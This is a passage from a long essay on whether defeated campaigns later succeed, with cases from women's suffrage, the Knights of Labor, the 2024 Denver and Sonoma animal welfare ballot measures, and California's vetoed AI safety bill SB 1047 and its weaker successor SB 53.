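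The liquor trade was better at getting men to the polls. In 1906 Oregon's brewers and liquor wholesalers secretly asked each of the state's 2,000 retailers to bring in 25 votes, or 50,000 in total. The suffrage measure lost with 47,075 votes against it. But a long run of victories may have made the trade careless. Suffragists had not won a state for fourteen years when they campaigned quietly in Washington in 1910. They spent no more than $6,000 and won 64 percent of the vote. A liquor campaign manager complained that the brewers had been off guard. Ben Depoorter thinks winners can fall into this kind of false security, although the brewers did not make the same mistake in California a year later.

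### Does defeat lead to better tactics?

In *Out of the Parlors and into the Streets* (2003), the sociologist Holly McCammon tried to explain the timing of a state's first suffrage parade. Parades were a bold step for women who had mostly campaigned through private meetings and quiet lobbying. McCammon examined 44 states, leaving out four where women had full voting rights before 1905 and two that lacked data. She tested 19 possible explanations, covering the movement's own features, political and social conditions, and the spread of ideas from other places.

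Suffragists were more likely to adopt parades after political defeats. Parades were also more likely where the movement included varied organizations, the state association was decentralized, members were in open conflict, or suffragists were raising funds, and where the national association offered encouragement. Strong third parties, close competition between parties, and parades in neighboring states made no clear difference. McCammon concluded that defeat, more than political opportunity, pushed suffragists to change their tactics.

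With 19 explanations, we would expect about one to pass the usual statistical test by chance. McCammon also ran a final model using only the factors that were already significant, which can make the remaining results look stronger than they are. But King and Cornwall (2005), in *Specialists and Generalists*, looked at the movement's wider mix of tactics and reached a similar conclusion, that state campaigners tended to keep using familiar tactics unless they suffered a major defeat.

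Neither finding shows whether the new tactics helped suffragists win. *How Movements Win*, an earlier study of suffrage victories by McCammon, Campbell and colleagues, found that suffragists benefited from "gendered opportunities", or changes in women's position and in ideas about their proper role. Twenty-nine states had given women significant voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment, some through their legislatures. If the study is right, suffragists needed more than a new tactic to win, and losing campaigns could produce only part of the social change that helped them.

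The referendum results don't show that parades were decisive either. New York's suffragists held a parade of 30,000 marchers on Fifth Avenue in 1915 and lost, then marched again in 1917 and won. Boston's 1915 parade drew at least 200,000 spectators, but the Massachusetts measure lost by nearly two to one. California's suffragists won in 1911 after holding only one parade, a march of 300 women through Oakland in 1908.

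## The Knights of Labor, which did not recover from defeat

New York's suffragists kept their organization together after losing in 1915 and won two years later, but the Knights of Labor collapsed after losing a series of strikes in 1886 and 1887. The Knights were briefly the largest labor organization in the world, with roughly 700,000 members in the summer of 1886. By 1890 they had at most 100,000.

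Kim Voss points out in *The collapse of a social movement* (1996) that scholars of social movements seldom study such failures, although they are common. More than half of the American movement organizations in sociologist William Gamson's representative sample failed partly or completely. Voss blames the Knights' collapse mostly on unusually powerful employers, but she also thinks the Knights lacked a "fortifying myth," her term for a shared account of a defeat that gives members a reason to continue.

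### Rapid growth and rapid collapse

The Knights began in 1869 as a secret society of Philadelphia garment workers. A new member knelt, took an oath and promised never to speak or write the order's name in public. After Terence Powderly became its leader in 1879, the order gave up secrecy and cut back its rituals. It took in less-skilled workers, women and immigrants, most of whom the craft unions ignored, though it opposed Chinese immigration. According to Macmillan's textbook account, *The Knights of Labor*, its members believed that everything of value came from honest labor. They wanted an economy based on cooperation instead of competition for private gain.

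*Knights Across the Atlantic*, a history of the order, puts its membership at about 10,000 in 1878, 50,000 in 1883 and 70,000 in 1884. At the peak in 1886, about nine members in ten had belonged for two years or less. Historians often credit the rush to a strike in 1885 in which the Knights supposedly beat the railroad owner Jay Gould. Biggs (2003), in *Positive feedback in collective mobilization*, found that the strike was largely not a victory. He argues that the order grew because each person's decision to join affected the next person's. A worker who strikes alone gets fired, but one who strikes with the whole factory has some hope of winning and less fear of punishment. News of strikes elsewhere raised workers' hopes further. In May 1886 more than 200,000 Americans struck for a shorter working day.

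Biggs notes that this kind of process can also reverse, since people who join because others are joining may leave because others are leaving. Employers granted some of the strikers' demands and then counterattacked. The Knights lost a second strike on Gould's railroads that spring. On 4 May somebody threw a bomb at police during a labor rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square, and hostility to unions grew across the country. In the autumn Chicago's meatpackers withdrew the eight-hour day they had granted in May, and Powderly ordered the workers who resisted to return to work. In Louisiana in November 1887, white vigilantes killed at least thirty Black people to end a strike by sugar workers the Knights had organized.

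Most members left in 1886 and 1887, according to the wiki article *Knights of Labor*. The order may still have been larger in 1890 than in 1884, which would mean it lost mainly people who had just joined. But membership never surged again. The depression of 1893 ended the order's importance, and its last local, with fifty members, left in 1949.

Members who had joined during the surge also had less reason to stay. The historian Robert Weir argues that the old secrecy and rituals had kept the order small but tied its members to one another. Newer members had joined for higher wages and shorter hours, which the Knights could no longer deliver. This fits Hahrie Han's later finding that activists stay more out of commitment to each other than to the issue.

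### The strength of the employers

Voss used records of the Knights' local branches in New Jersey to test several explanations for the collapse. *The Collapse of the Knights of Labor* (2007), an essay on her work and that of two historians, reports the results. Between 1887 and 1895, branches were more likely to fail in places where employers had formed an association. From 1880 to 1886, they had been less likely to fail in such places, probably because employers organized where the Knights were doing well. If so, the later result is more striking, because branches in those places would have been expected to last.

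The same records count against an older theory that skilled workers left because unskilled ones were joining. Skilled branches did not fail more often where less-skilled workers had organized, and ethnic diversity made no difference either. Branches seem to have failed somewhat more often in towns where the Knights' candidates had won elections, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. All of this evidence comes from one state, which Voss chose for its good records.

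Voss also compared the United States with England and France. Until the 1880s, the labor movements in all three countries developed in much the same way, starting with skilled craftsmen and later beginning to admit other workers. Britain had a similar rush of strikes and new members in 1889 and 1890, and employers there also took back much of what the new unions had won. But many of those unions survived at a smaller size, and when strikes spread again in the twentieth century, the unions grew until they dominated the British labor movement. By then, no inclusive American union was large enough to do the same, and the American Federation of Labor (AFL), founded in 1886 and made up mostly of craft unions, was already the established labor organization.

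In Voss's account, most British employers had fewer resources than American ones and did not set out to destroy every union. French employers were as hostile as American ones, but French governments feared another revolution and were more willing to mediate. Voss told Maya Adereth in a 2021 interview that American officials either left employers alone or helped them. In 1886 they sent soldiers against strikers.

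Employers also gained politically. In many towns the Knights had backed independent labor parties that beat both Republicans and Democrats. The historian Leon Fink describes how the two parties then merged into "Citizens" tickets, while employers founded Law and Order Leagues to campaign against unions. Labor's opponents redrew electoral districts to their advantage, and many workers stopped supporting labor governments that had changed little in office. Once the threat had passed, the old parties returned with a firmer hold on working-class voters. Local governments moved some decisions from elected officials to courts and planning boards. Unlike the tobacco companies after 1980, these opponents ended up better protected against the next challenge.

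### Would a better story have saved the Knights?

The Knights taught that workers who united across trades would be strong enough to change the economy. In 1886 workers united on a larger scale than ever before, and they lost. Voss argues that nothing in the Knights' ideology let members see such a defeat as temporary. Many leaders of Britain's inclusive unions were socialists, who could treat a lost strike as one episode in a long class conflict. Sociologists Polletta and Chen cite Voss in *Narrative and Social Movements* for the general point that activists withstand setbacks by interpreting them as tests of character on the way to victory.

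This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about employers. We can't test it with the New Jersey records, because every branch belonged to the same order and presumably heard much the same ideas. That leaves the comparison between countries, and Britain had both a different ideology and weaker employers. With three countries and several differences among them, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

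A better test would be how the Knights' ideas fared under British employers. The order had branches in Britain and Ireland from 1883, but they had disappeared by the end of the century. Their disappearance slightly supports Voss's argument about ideology. But the branches belonged to an American organization that was collapsing, and they competed with the new British unions, so they might have failed whatever their members believed.

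According to a University of Wisconsin reading list, Voss's chapter argues that the Knights lost because organized employers were strong, not because the Knights were weak. The employers' strength does seem to have been the more important cause. No story about the defeat would have given a blacklisted worker his job back, but a story could have mattered more in the following years, when people who had been through 1886 had to decide whether to try again. Fink found that workers in many towns that had once elected labor tickets were reluctant to support the Populists, a left-wing party of the 1890s.

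Voss told Adereth that labor leaders also concluded from the defeat that they could not win by organizing a mass movement, and most of them held to this for generations. This may have been fair at first, since by her account the government always sided with employers when it intervened before the New Deal of the 1930s. But nobody could find out when their conclusion had stopped being true without trying a mass movement again. California's tobacco campaigners made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they assumed in 1988 that nobody could win a statewide vote.

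### How activists explain a defeat

The political scientist Karen Beckwith has studied these explanations directly, in a paper called *Narratives of Defeat*. She compared how several defeated movements described what had happened to them. Jan Wiklund, in *Smart management of defeat*, summarizes her conclusions for Swedish activists:

| How members describe the loss | Typical account | Likely effect |
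|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | "We were fooled" | They feel ashamed and are unlikely to try again |
| Honorable struggle | We gave our opponents so much trouble that they will hesitate next time | They are much more likely to come back |
| Lesson | We learned a lot and will do it differently | They are much more likely to come back |

Wiklund applies this to Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power. Opponents lost and said that the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and others had deceived them. He thinks the resulting shame explains why Sweden later had almost no anti-nuclear movement. A simpler explanation is that many people may have thought the matter settled, because parliament promised after the referendum to close the country's reactors by 2010.

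The tobacco campaigns fit Beckwith's pattern, since the national health groups talked of betrayal and recovered more slowly than the Californians. But cause and effect are hard to separate in such cases. People who still see a way to win have good reason to talk about lessons, while those who have already decided to quit may find it easier to say someone cheated them.

*All is not lost* (Beckwith, 2016) follows the coalfield communities around Parkside Colliery, in northwest England, through two campaigns, which makes it easier to see who came back. The first was the British miners' strike of 1984–85, a crushing defeat for the miners' union, and the second was a later campaign against pit closures. Beckwith concentrates on the women who took part. She also lists ways a loss can prevent a second attempt, such as strengthening opponents or driving away potential supporters. In the worst cases,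 the winners imprison or kill activists. The communities around Parkside were willing to fight again, but the later campaign did not save the colliery.

### When a comforting story does harm

A story that keeps people going may also keep them from questioning their strategy. Polletta and Chen describe an experiment in which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story and circle every "false note" in it. The more absorbed the readers were, the fewer false notes they circled and the more their beliefs matched those the story implied. The experiment did not involve activists, but a defeated campaigner has strong reasons to become absorbed in a story that presents the loss as a step toward victory. The political scientist Masket argues in *Learning from Loss* that a political party's explanation of a lost election can strongly influence what the party does next,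 even if the explanation is wrong.

One popular story of this kind comes from the American activist Bill Moyer, whose Movement Action Plan divides a successful movement's life into stages. Engler and Engler, in *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, explain that rapid growth in the fourth stage leads to a fifth, the "perception of failure." Activists who know this may be less likely to give up. But people in a movement that has actually failed will also perceive failure. A member of the Knights who applied Moyer's plan in 1887 would have concluded that the order was progressing normally, though it never recovered. Evan Wolfson's speech about losing forward is also a fortifying story, but it comes with conditions.

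Treating a defeat as a lesson can mislead people too. De Moor and Wahlström (2019), in *Narrating political opportunities*, followed climate activists as they planned protests for the 2015 United Nations summit in Paris. Many remembered the protests at the 2009 Copenhagen summit as a defeat and cited that defeat to argue for a new strategy, while those who remembered a success wanted to carry on as before. This account of defeat led the movement to change, but its planners tended to assume that Paris would be like Copenhagen and overlooked opportunities that had appeared since.

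Experienced activists in Lebanon disagreed about whether to pass on such stories. For *‘Failure in the air’*, the anthropologist Fuad Musallam spent fourteen months with them in Beirut in 2013 and 2014, after their campaign to enter parliament had fallen apart and parliament had postponed the election. They had no lasting organization, and some dropped out. Others kept meeting and retelling stories of past protests, which Musallam thinks helped them continue to see themselves as activists. When students began protesting against higher tuition fees in 2014, some veterans of a failed 2008 campaign wanted to warn them, while others wanted to protect them from the older generation's gloom. The warnings would have been useful, because the students faced the same pressure from the university, betrayal by members of established parties and threats to their financial aid.

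### What outlived the order

An organization can lose its capacity after a defeat while the wider movement keeps some of it. New York's suffragists kept theirs inside the Woman Suffrage Party. The Knights could not keep theirs, but many former members joined groups that dealt more directly with their own trade or problem.

The clearest case is in the coal mines. In 1890 the Knights' national assembly of miners merged with a rival union to form the United Mine Workers, which admitted everyone who worked in a mine, regardless of skill. An organized group of people thus moved from the Knights into a union that lasted. When mass organizing returned in the 1930s, the Mine Workers' president, John L. Lewis, led the new industrial unions. But miners had strong reasons to organize with or without the Knights, and much had happened in the intervening 45 years.

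Other inheritances are harder to trace. Weir notes that the Knights sang "Storm the Fort" and that the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union founded in 1905, sang a very similar song called "Hold the Fort." But according to the 2007 essay, the later union could have picked up the tune from any number of groups in between. The Knights' interest in politics also had a counterpart in the AFL. Archer, in *Unions, Courts, and Parties*, shows that the federation came close to founding a labor party in 1894, when most of its unions came to the annual convention with instructions to support independent political action. This followed another series of industrial defeats, so it is doubtful how much of it came from the Knights.

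Skilled workers who left the Knights could usually join a craft union, but less-skilled workers had no similar option outside a few industries such as mining. Less-skilled workers were the people the Knights had done most to bring into the labor movement, and no other organization of that size recruited them until the 1930s.

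## Animal welfare ballot measures in Denver and Sonoma County

In November 2024, campaigners lost votes on banning slaughterhouses and fur sales in Denver and large animal farms in Sonoma County, California. They want to end factory farming, and nobody knows whether they will, whereas anyone who studies the Knights of Labor or the suffragists already knows that the Knights collapsed and the suffragists won. The 2024 defeats are useful to study because a later victory can't be the reason we chose them. We can also compare what the organizers hoped to gain from losing with what they had a year or two later.

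### The 2024 votes

Pro-Animal Future, a group founded in early 2023, wrote both Denver measures. Direct Action Everywhere, a Berkeley group known for investigating farms and removing animals from them, led the coalition behind Sonoma County's Measure J. The measure concerned "concentrated animal feeding operations," a federal category for farms that confine large numbers of animals.

| Measure | What it would have done | In favor (%) | Supporters' money | Opponents' money |
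|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver slaughterhouse ban | Closed the city's only slaughterhouse | 36 | About $300,000 for the whole Denver campaign | Over $2 million |
| Denver fur ban | Ended sales of most new fur products | 42 | Included above | About $700,000 |
| Sonoma County Measure J | Made about two dozen large farms shrink or close within three years | 15 | About $260,000 | About $2.2 million |

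Most of these figures come from the organizers, though Denver and Sonoma County both require campaigns to disclose their spending. Public News Service (2024) gives similar totals for Measure J.

The Denver slaughterhouse, owned by Superior Farms, takes in up to 500,000 young sheep a year (Hussain, 2024, *Denver could become the first city to ban slaughterhouses*). Pro-Animal Future thought voters were unlikely to close it but expected the fur ban to pass easily, since nearby Boulder had narrowly approved one in 2021. But the group tried to close a loophole in Boulder's law, and its wording also covered felt cowboy hats and fly-fishing lures. The National Western Stock Show, a popular Denver institution, paid for a campaign against the fur ban. The group could not correct the text because a measure's wording is final once volunteers start collecting signatures, about a year and a half before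 the vote.

In Sonoma County, both main parties, the county supervisors and every city council opposed Measure J, according to Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat*. Direct Action Everywhere won a similar ban in Berkeley the same day, with 62 percent of the vote and less than $9,000. But the only operation the ban would have affected, the stables at a racetrack, had already closed.

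### What the organizers hoped to gain

Natalie Fulton of Pro-Animal Future told Iowa PBS's *Denver Voters to Decide on Packing Plant* (2024) in June that the group's main goal was a statewide ban on factory farming, and that the Denver measure was meant to build momentum for it. Aidan Kankyoku, the group's strategy lead, later explained its original reasoning in a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives* (2025). He and his colleagues had interviewed nearly 200 meat-eaters and concluded that people resented being told what to eat but might support changes to the food system as voters. They also thought a vote would give activists a concrete goal. The group hoped to build "an army of activists" through local campaigns, because a statewide measure in Colorado needs about ten times as many signatures as a local one.

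Before Measure J, Direct Action Everywhere helped introduce a 2022 California bill to stop new factory farms. The bill died in committee without a vote, as one of the group's organizers recalled in Faunalytics' *Will Sonoma County, California’s Measure J Set A Precedent For Stopping Factory*. In How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *Almira Tanner & Aidan Kankyoku on their grassroots ballot initiatives*, a podcast interview recorded after the vote on Measure J, lead organizer Almira Tanner said that a July 2023 poll had found 56 percent in favor of such a ban. People with experience of ballot measures had told her they wanted support in the high 60s before starting. Her group went ahead because it was more willing to fail and saw "the value in losing."

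Kankyoku bases his case for "losing forward" on history. He notes that Californians rejected legal cannabis by 67 percent to 33 in 1972, and that statewide proposals kept failing until 2012, when four of six passed. He also cites same-sex marriage and women's suffrage. These are all causes that won, so his argument has the same bias as Evan Wolfson's list of earlier struggles over marriage. He also assumes that the lost votes changed public opinion, although opinion could have changed without them.

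### What they had afterwards

Nearly 200 locals volunteered on the Denver campaign over 18 months, and about 100 others traveled there or made calls from elsewhere. They collected 32,000 signatures without paying anyone, spoke with more than 20,000 people and put up over 7,000 posters. In Sonoma County, campaigners collected about 20,000 signatures, according to California Insider's *California county rejects ballot measure to outlaw large cattle, poultry farms*.

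Few of the Denver volunteers stayed. Kankyoku wrote in 2025 that about a dozen experienced leaders would probably remain, but that the group would have to rebuild most of the rest of its volunteer base. He had hoped that a clear goal and an end date would keep people involved for longer than usual, but they did not. After ten years in such groups, he no longer thinks a campaign model should depend on keeping volunteers. His account is fairly reliable because it counts against his own strategy.

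His claim that the campaign brought "huge numbers of people" closer to his side is much weaker. He compares the vegans and vegetarians in Denver, at most 10 percent of the population, with the 36 percent who voted to ban slaughterhouses. But many meat eaters may have disliked slaughterhouses before the campaign. He says in the podcast that the group's most expensive poll, from early summer 2023, found 36 percent in favor, 49 percent against and 15 percent undecided. If that poll was right, support was no higher after the campaign than before it. The group's other early polls gave such mixed results that it ignored them all.

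Support for Measure J fell during the campaign, from 56 percent in July 2023 to 42 percent the following March and 15 percent at the ballot. These figures are only roughly comparable because the first poll asked about the general idea, not the final text. The March drop came before most of the advertising. After the vote, another poll by Tanner's group found that over half of respondents still thought society should move away from factory farming. That suggests the defeat didn't turn people against the broader cause, but there is no sign that the campaign won them over to it.

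Organizers in both places are encouraged by their opponents' arguments. The campaign against the slaughterhouse ban used the slogans "wrong approach" and "goes too far," and Measure J's opponents said that the bad farms were somewhere else. Hardly anyone publicly defended factory farming, which Kankyoku considers a big win. But opponents of a popular-sounding measure usually attack its details because that is easier, so their slogans are little evidence of what they would accept later.

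One organizer told NorCal Public Media that Measure J had led to more than 150 press articles. Cassie King, another organizer, told NorthBay biz in *Lessons from ‘J’ school* that it had started tens of thousands of conversations and that people were now discussing more specific rules on animal welfare. Tanner said that one of the campaign's smaller goals was to create "major contention" in the county and that it had done an exceptional job. The campaign could hardly have failed by that standard, but some of the controversy hurt it. Supporters of the measure told campaigners that they were afraid to say they supported it, and some groups asked to leave the coalition.

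The opponents gained something too. They learned in Denver that a story about lost jobs worked, and they now have allies and hired lobbyists who know the subject. In Sonoma County, they can cite the 85 to 15 percent vote whenever anyone proposes stricter farm rules. Tim Hyde of RJ Reynolds saw this danger in 1994, when he warned a rival tobacco company against a ballot measure it was likely to lose.

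### Learning from Denver and Portland

Kankyoku had thought a ballot measure would let his group bypass politicians. The group didn't contact the city council. Its opponents spent over $600,000 on lobbyists, which he considered a waste until election day. The Denver Post, the mayor and several unions opposed the slaughterhouse ban, and the Denver Democratic Party's central committee voted 207 to 12 against it. A lobbyist told him afterwards that the party's position alone could move the result by 20 points.

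This may not explain the defeat. Berkeley's Democrats also opposed the ban there, but it passed easily. Kankyoku said on the podcast that he considered the endorsement less important than most of his colleagues did. The group drew a plausible lesson about courting politicians early, but its members disagreed about why they had lost.

Pro-Animal Future also tried a cheaper approach in 2024, in Portland, Oregon. It sent city council candidates a questionnaire about animal policy, then offered volunteers and donations to those whose answers it liked. Five of the twelve people elected had its endorsement and had committed to policies such as bans on fur and foie gras. Kankyoku says this took a small fraction of the work and money that Denver did, and won the group allies, whereas the Denver campaign had made enemies. Portland was electing an entirely new council that year, so the opportunity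 was exceptional, and some of the five would presumably have won anyway. Even so, the comparison suggests that the group could have learned the importance of politicians while spending less than it did in Denver.

### The foie gras votes of 2026

After the defeats, Kankyoku planned an easier measure in at least one city and a measure against factory farms in another. Tanner said Direct Action Everywhere had no immediate plans for another ballot measure.

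In Denver, Pro-Animal Future's local branch chose foie gras, the fattened liver of force-fed ducks and geese, as the target of its next ballot measure. According to the Denver Gazette (2025), activists had been protesting outside restaurants that served it, and some chefs had taken it off their menus. In December 2025 the group filed 16,000 signatures, which more than eighty volunteers had spent 2,000 hours collecting. That was as many signatures per measure as in the previous campaign, so the group had rebuilt its volunteer base.

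The campaign's director, Justin Clark, said in Westword's *Duck! Push to Get Foie Gras Ban on Denver Ballot* (2025) that the group had learned that the fur ban was too complicated and that opponents had controlled the discussion in 2024 by talking about jobs. This time the group targeted one practice, force-feeding, which polls showed was unpopular. Nobody in Denver produces foie gras, so no local farm or factory would close.

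In November 2026, Denver voters passed a ban on foie gras with 67.4 percent of the vote, and voters in Washington, D.C., passed a similar one with 73.2 percent. *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026) quotes these figures from the Humane League, an animal welfare group. Earlier American bans on foie gras were not passed by ballot measure, according to Ballotpedia.

In Denver, we can trace the organization and its lessons from the defeat to the victory. But the second measure was also far easier to pass, since fewer than 20 restaurants in the city served foie gras, according to The Denver Focal's *Denver Voters Back Foie Gras Ban by 36 Points* (2026). Pro-Animal Future had not fought a losing campaign in Washington, yet its measure did even better there, which suggests that voters did not need one to prepare them. Washington is a more liberal city, though, and campaigners there could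 use what the group had learned in Denver, so the comparison does not rule out some benefit from the defeats.

The Denver group is preparing to back candidates in the city's April 2027 election, which will be a better test of whether politicians want its support. A restaurant association has already called the foie gras ban "a slippery slope." Hunting groups backed an amendment to make hunting and fishing a constitutional right in Colorado, but voters rejected it in November 2026 (Ross, 2026, *Colorado voters reject amendment making hunting and fishing a constitutional right*). The amendment would have limited what animal advocates could do through the state, but it concerned wildlife and may have had nothing to do with the 2024 Denver votes.

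### Is winning underrated?

James Ozden, a co-host of the podcast that interviewed Kankyoku and Tanner, argued in November 2024 that activists should choose achievable goals. He says people want to feel effective and leave when they see little progress, and the most experienced take their knowledge and contacts with them. People also prefer to join a winning group, so one victory can bring in volunteers for the next campaign. Ozden adds that a campaign with an end date gives people a chance to rest before they burn out.

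He gave the two Denver measures as his example of a well-chosen campaign, which he thought were small enough to win and bold enough to inspire people. In March 2025 he added that maybe they had not been winnable enough. Activists who accept his advice still have to judge beforehand what they can win, and Pro-Animal Future misjudged even the fur ban.

Ozden draws on a survey of 120 academics who study protest and social movements. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, ran the survey with another organization and chose many of the academics for their contributions to the field, according to its *An expert survey on social movements and protest*. Ozden reports that they ranked achievable demands as the second most important tactical or strategic factor in a movement's success. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports that they ranked the strategic use of nonviolent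 disruption first and having ambitious goals lower. These are informed opinions, but the survey did not measure what happens to a group after it loses. As Kim Voss observed, scholars seldom study failed movements, which may also affect their views on what makes others succeed.

Pro-Animal Future's founders had found some support for Ozden's view in an earlier study of current and former animal rights organizers. The organizers' burnout most likely came mainly from doubt about whether their work made a difference. But the Denver volunteers stayed about as long as those in Kankyoku's previous campaigns, so the defeat may not have driven away more people than usual. Nobody has yet reported whether the volunteers who won in 2026 are staying longer.

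The usual reply to Ozden is that campaigns with impossible demands can change what people talk about. Occupy Wall Street refused to make specific demands in 2011, but its slogan about the 99 percent became a common way to talk about inequality. The climate group Extinction Rebellion made the nearly impossible demand that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, and Ozden himself credits it with moving the climate debate. He accepts that such campaigns have value, but thinks that groups without concrete wins struggle to last. Others may then have to turn the public's interest into laws.

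Some animal advocates still run campaigns they expect to lose. In Oregon, a proposed ballot measure would have made hunting, fishing and slaughtering livestock a crime. Even its backers did not expect voters to approve it, and saw it as one step in a long journey (Sherwood, 2026, *Push to ban Oregon hunting, fishing fails first of two initiative signature*). It failed its first signature check that July.

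Small victories have a drawback too, because a group can spend years winning things that matter little. The foie gras ban took a dish off the menu in a few restaurants, while Denver's slaughterhouse could keep killing up to half a million sheep a year. Ozden's argument depends on such wins leading to larger ones, but Pro-Animal Future has not yet put the slaughterhouse to Denver's voters again.

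## California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

Denver's animal advocates lost because most voters disagreed with them, but SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, passed both houses of the legislature before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly one year after the veto, he signed a weaker bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and in September 2026 Newsom asked experts to consider two requirements from SB 1047. Some of these developments had causes other than the failed campaign, so this is a less clear case of losing forward than it looks.

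### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in computing power to train. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth as many calculations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill covered no model that existed at the time.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing the tests it would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a serious crime that the model committed on its own. The developer could not have released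 the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Outside auditors would have checked whether developers complied. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for the audits and updated the definition of covered models. According to the same committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 also included protection for employees who reported violations, a requirement that large data centers check whether customers planned to train a covered model, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

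SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general hold a developer liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offenses. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

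The shutdown requirement alarmed developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off other people's copies. In June 2024 the committee proposed limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls. It also proposed removing a clause that let developers exempt a model by certifying that it was safe. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers had to certify a model before training it, when they had nothing to test.

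### Supporters and opponents

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and organize support. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* also lists many technology companies and labor organizations as supporters.

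The opposition was much larger, with 165 companies and organizations registered against the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI's leaders opposed it too, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, told KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against purely hypothetical risks. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress quotes a letter that predicted a "chilling effect" on research. Some opponents said that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) calls misleading.

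The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the final version by 49 to 15 in August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Wiener's office. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favor. Either total was enough to pass the bill but short of the 54 votes the Assembly needs to override a veto.

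### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that a large model would face the same strict rules whether people used it for risky or basic tasks, and he wanted any law to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

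In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the governor was arguing both that the bill did not go far enough and that it went too far. He added that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, suggests that SB 1047's focus on large models was not his main concern. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 53 is therefore even more focused on the biggest developers than SB 1047 was. But it lacks a shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and liability for harm, all of which people in the industry had attacked. Newsom could reply that overlooking a dangerous small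 model matters less when a law mostly requires disclosure.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate the most advanced models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In their June 2025 report, they favored disclosure by developers, reporting of dangerous incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation, an approach they called "trust but verify." Transformer, which covers AI policy, observed that the recommendations mostly mirrored SB 1047, except that they hardly discussed legal liability.

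The Senate had already passed a smaller bill of Wiener's 37–0 in May, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). In July he added rules based on the experts' report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so the May vote is little evidence of support for the later law. Legislators weakened the expanded bill in late August and again in early September, then passed it 57–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics.

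Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. But they largely set their own standards. The committee's analyses of the two bills show what happened to each of SB 1047's main provisions.

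| SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result in California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan with tests giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Published plan, with standards the company chooses | Weakened |
| No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No such rule | Disappeared |
| Ability to shut a model down | No such rule | Disappeared; under study since September 2026 |
| Independent audits | Companies describe how they use outside assessors | Disappeared; voluntary assessments from 2027, mandatory ones under study |
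| Incident reports within 72 hours | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, for fewer kinds of incident | Weakened |
| Fines of up to 10% of computing costs, then 30% | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Attorney general can see unredacted safety records | Companies can black out trade secrets if they give a reason | Disappeared |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who handle critical safety risks | Weakened |
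| State board that can update which models the law covers | State department that advises the legislature | Weakened |
| Data centers check large customers | No such rule | Disappeared |
| CalCompute | CalCompute | Returned |

Some provisions of SB 53 were removed or weakened very late. The summer draft still required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, and protected contractors who reported dangers. According to a December 2025 article in San Francisco Public Press, the final wording also leaves thousands of lower-level employees without whistleblower protection. Another late change stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, the same kind of preemption that tobacco companies had sought in the 1990s.

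### New York and Illinois

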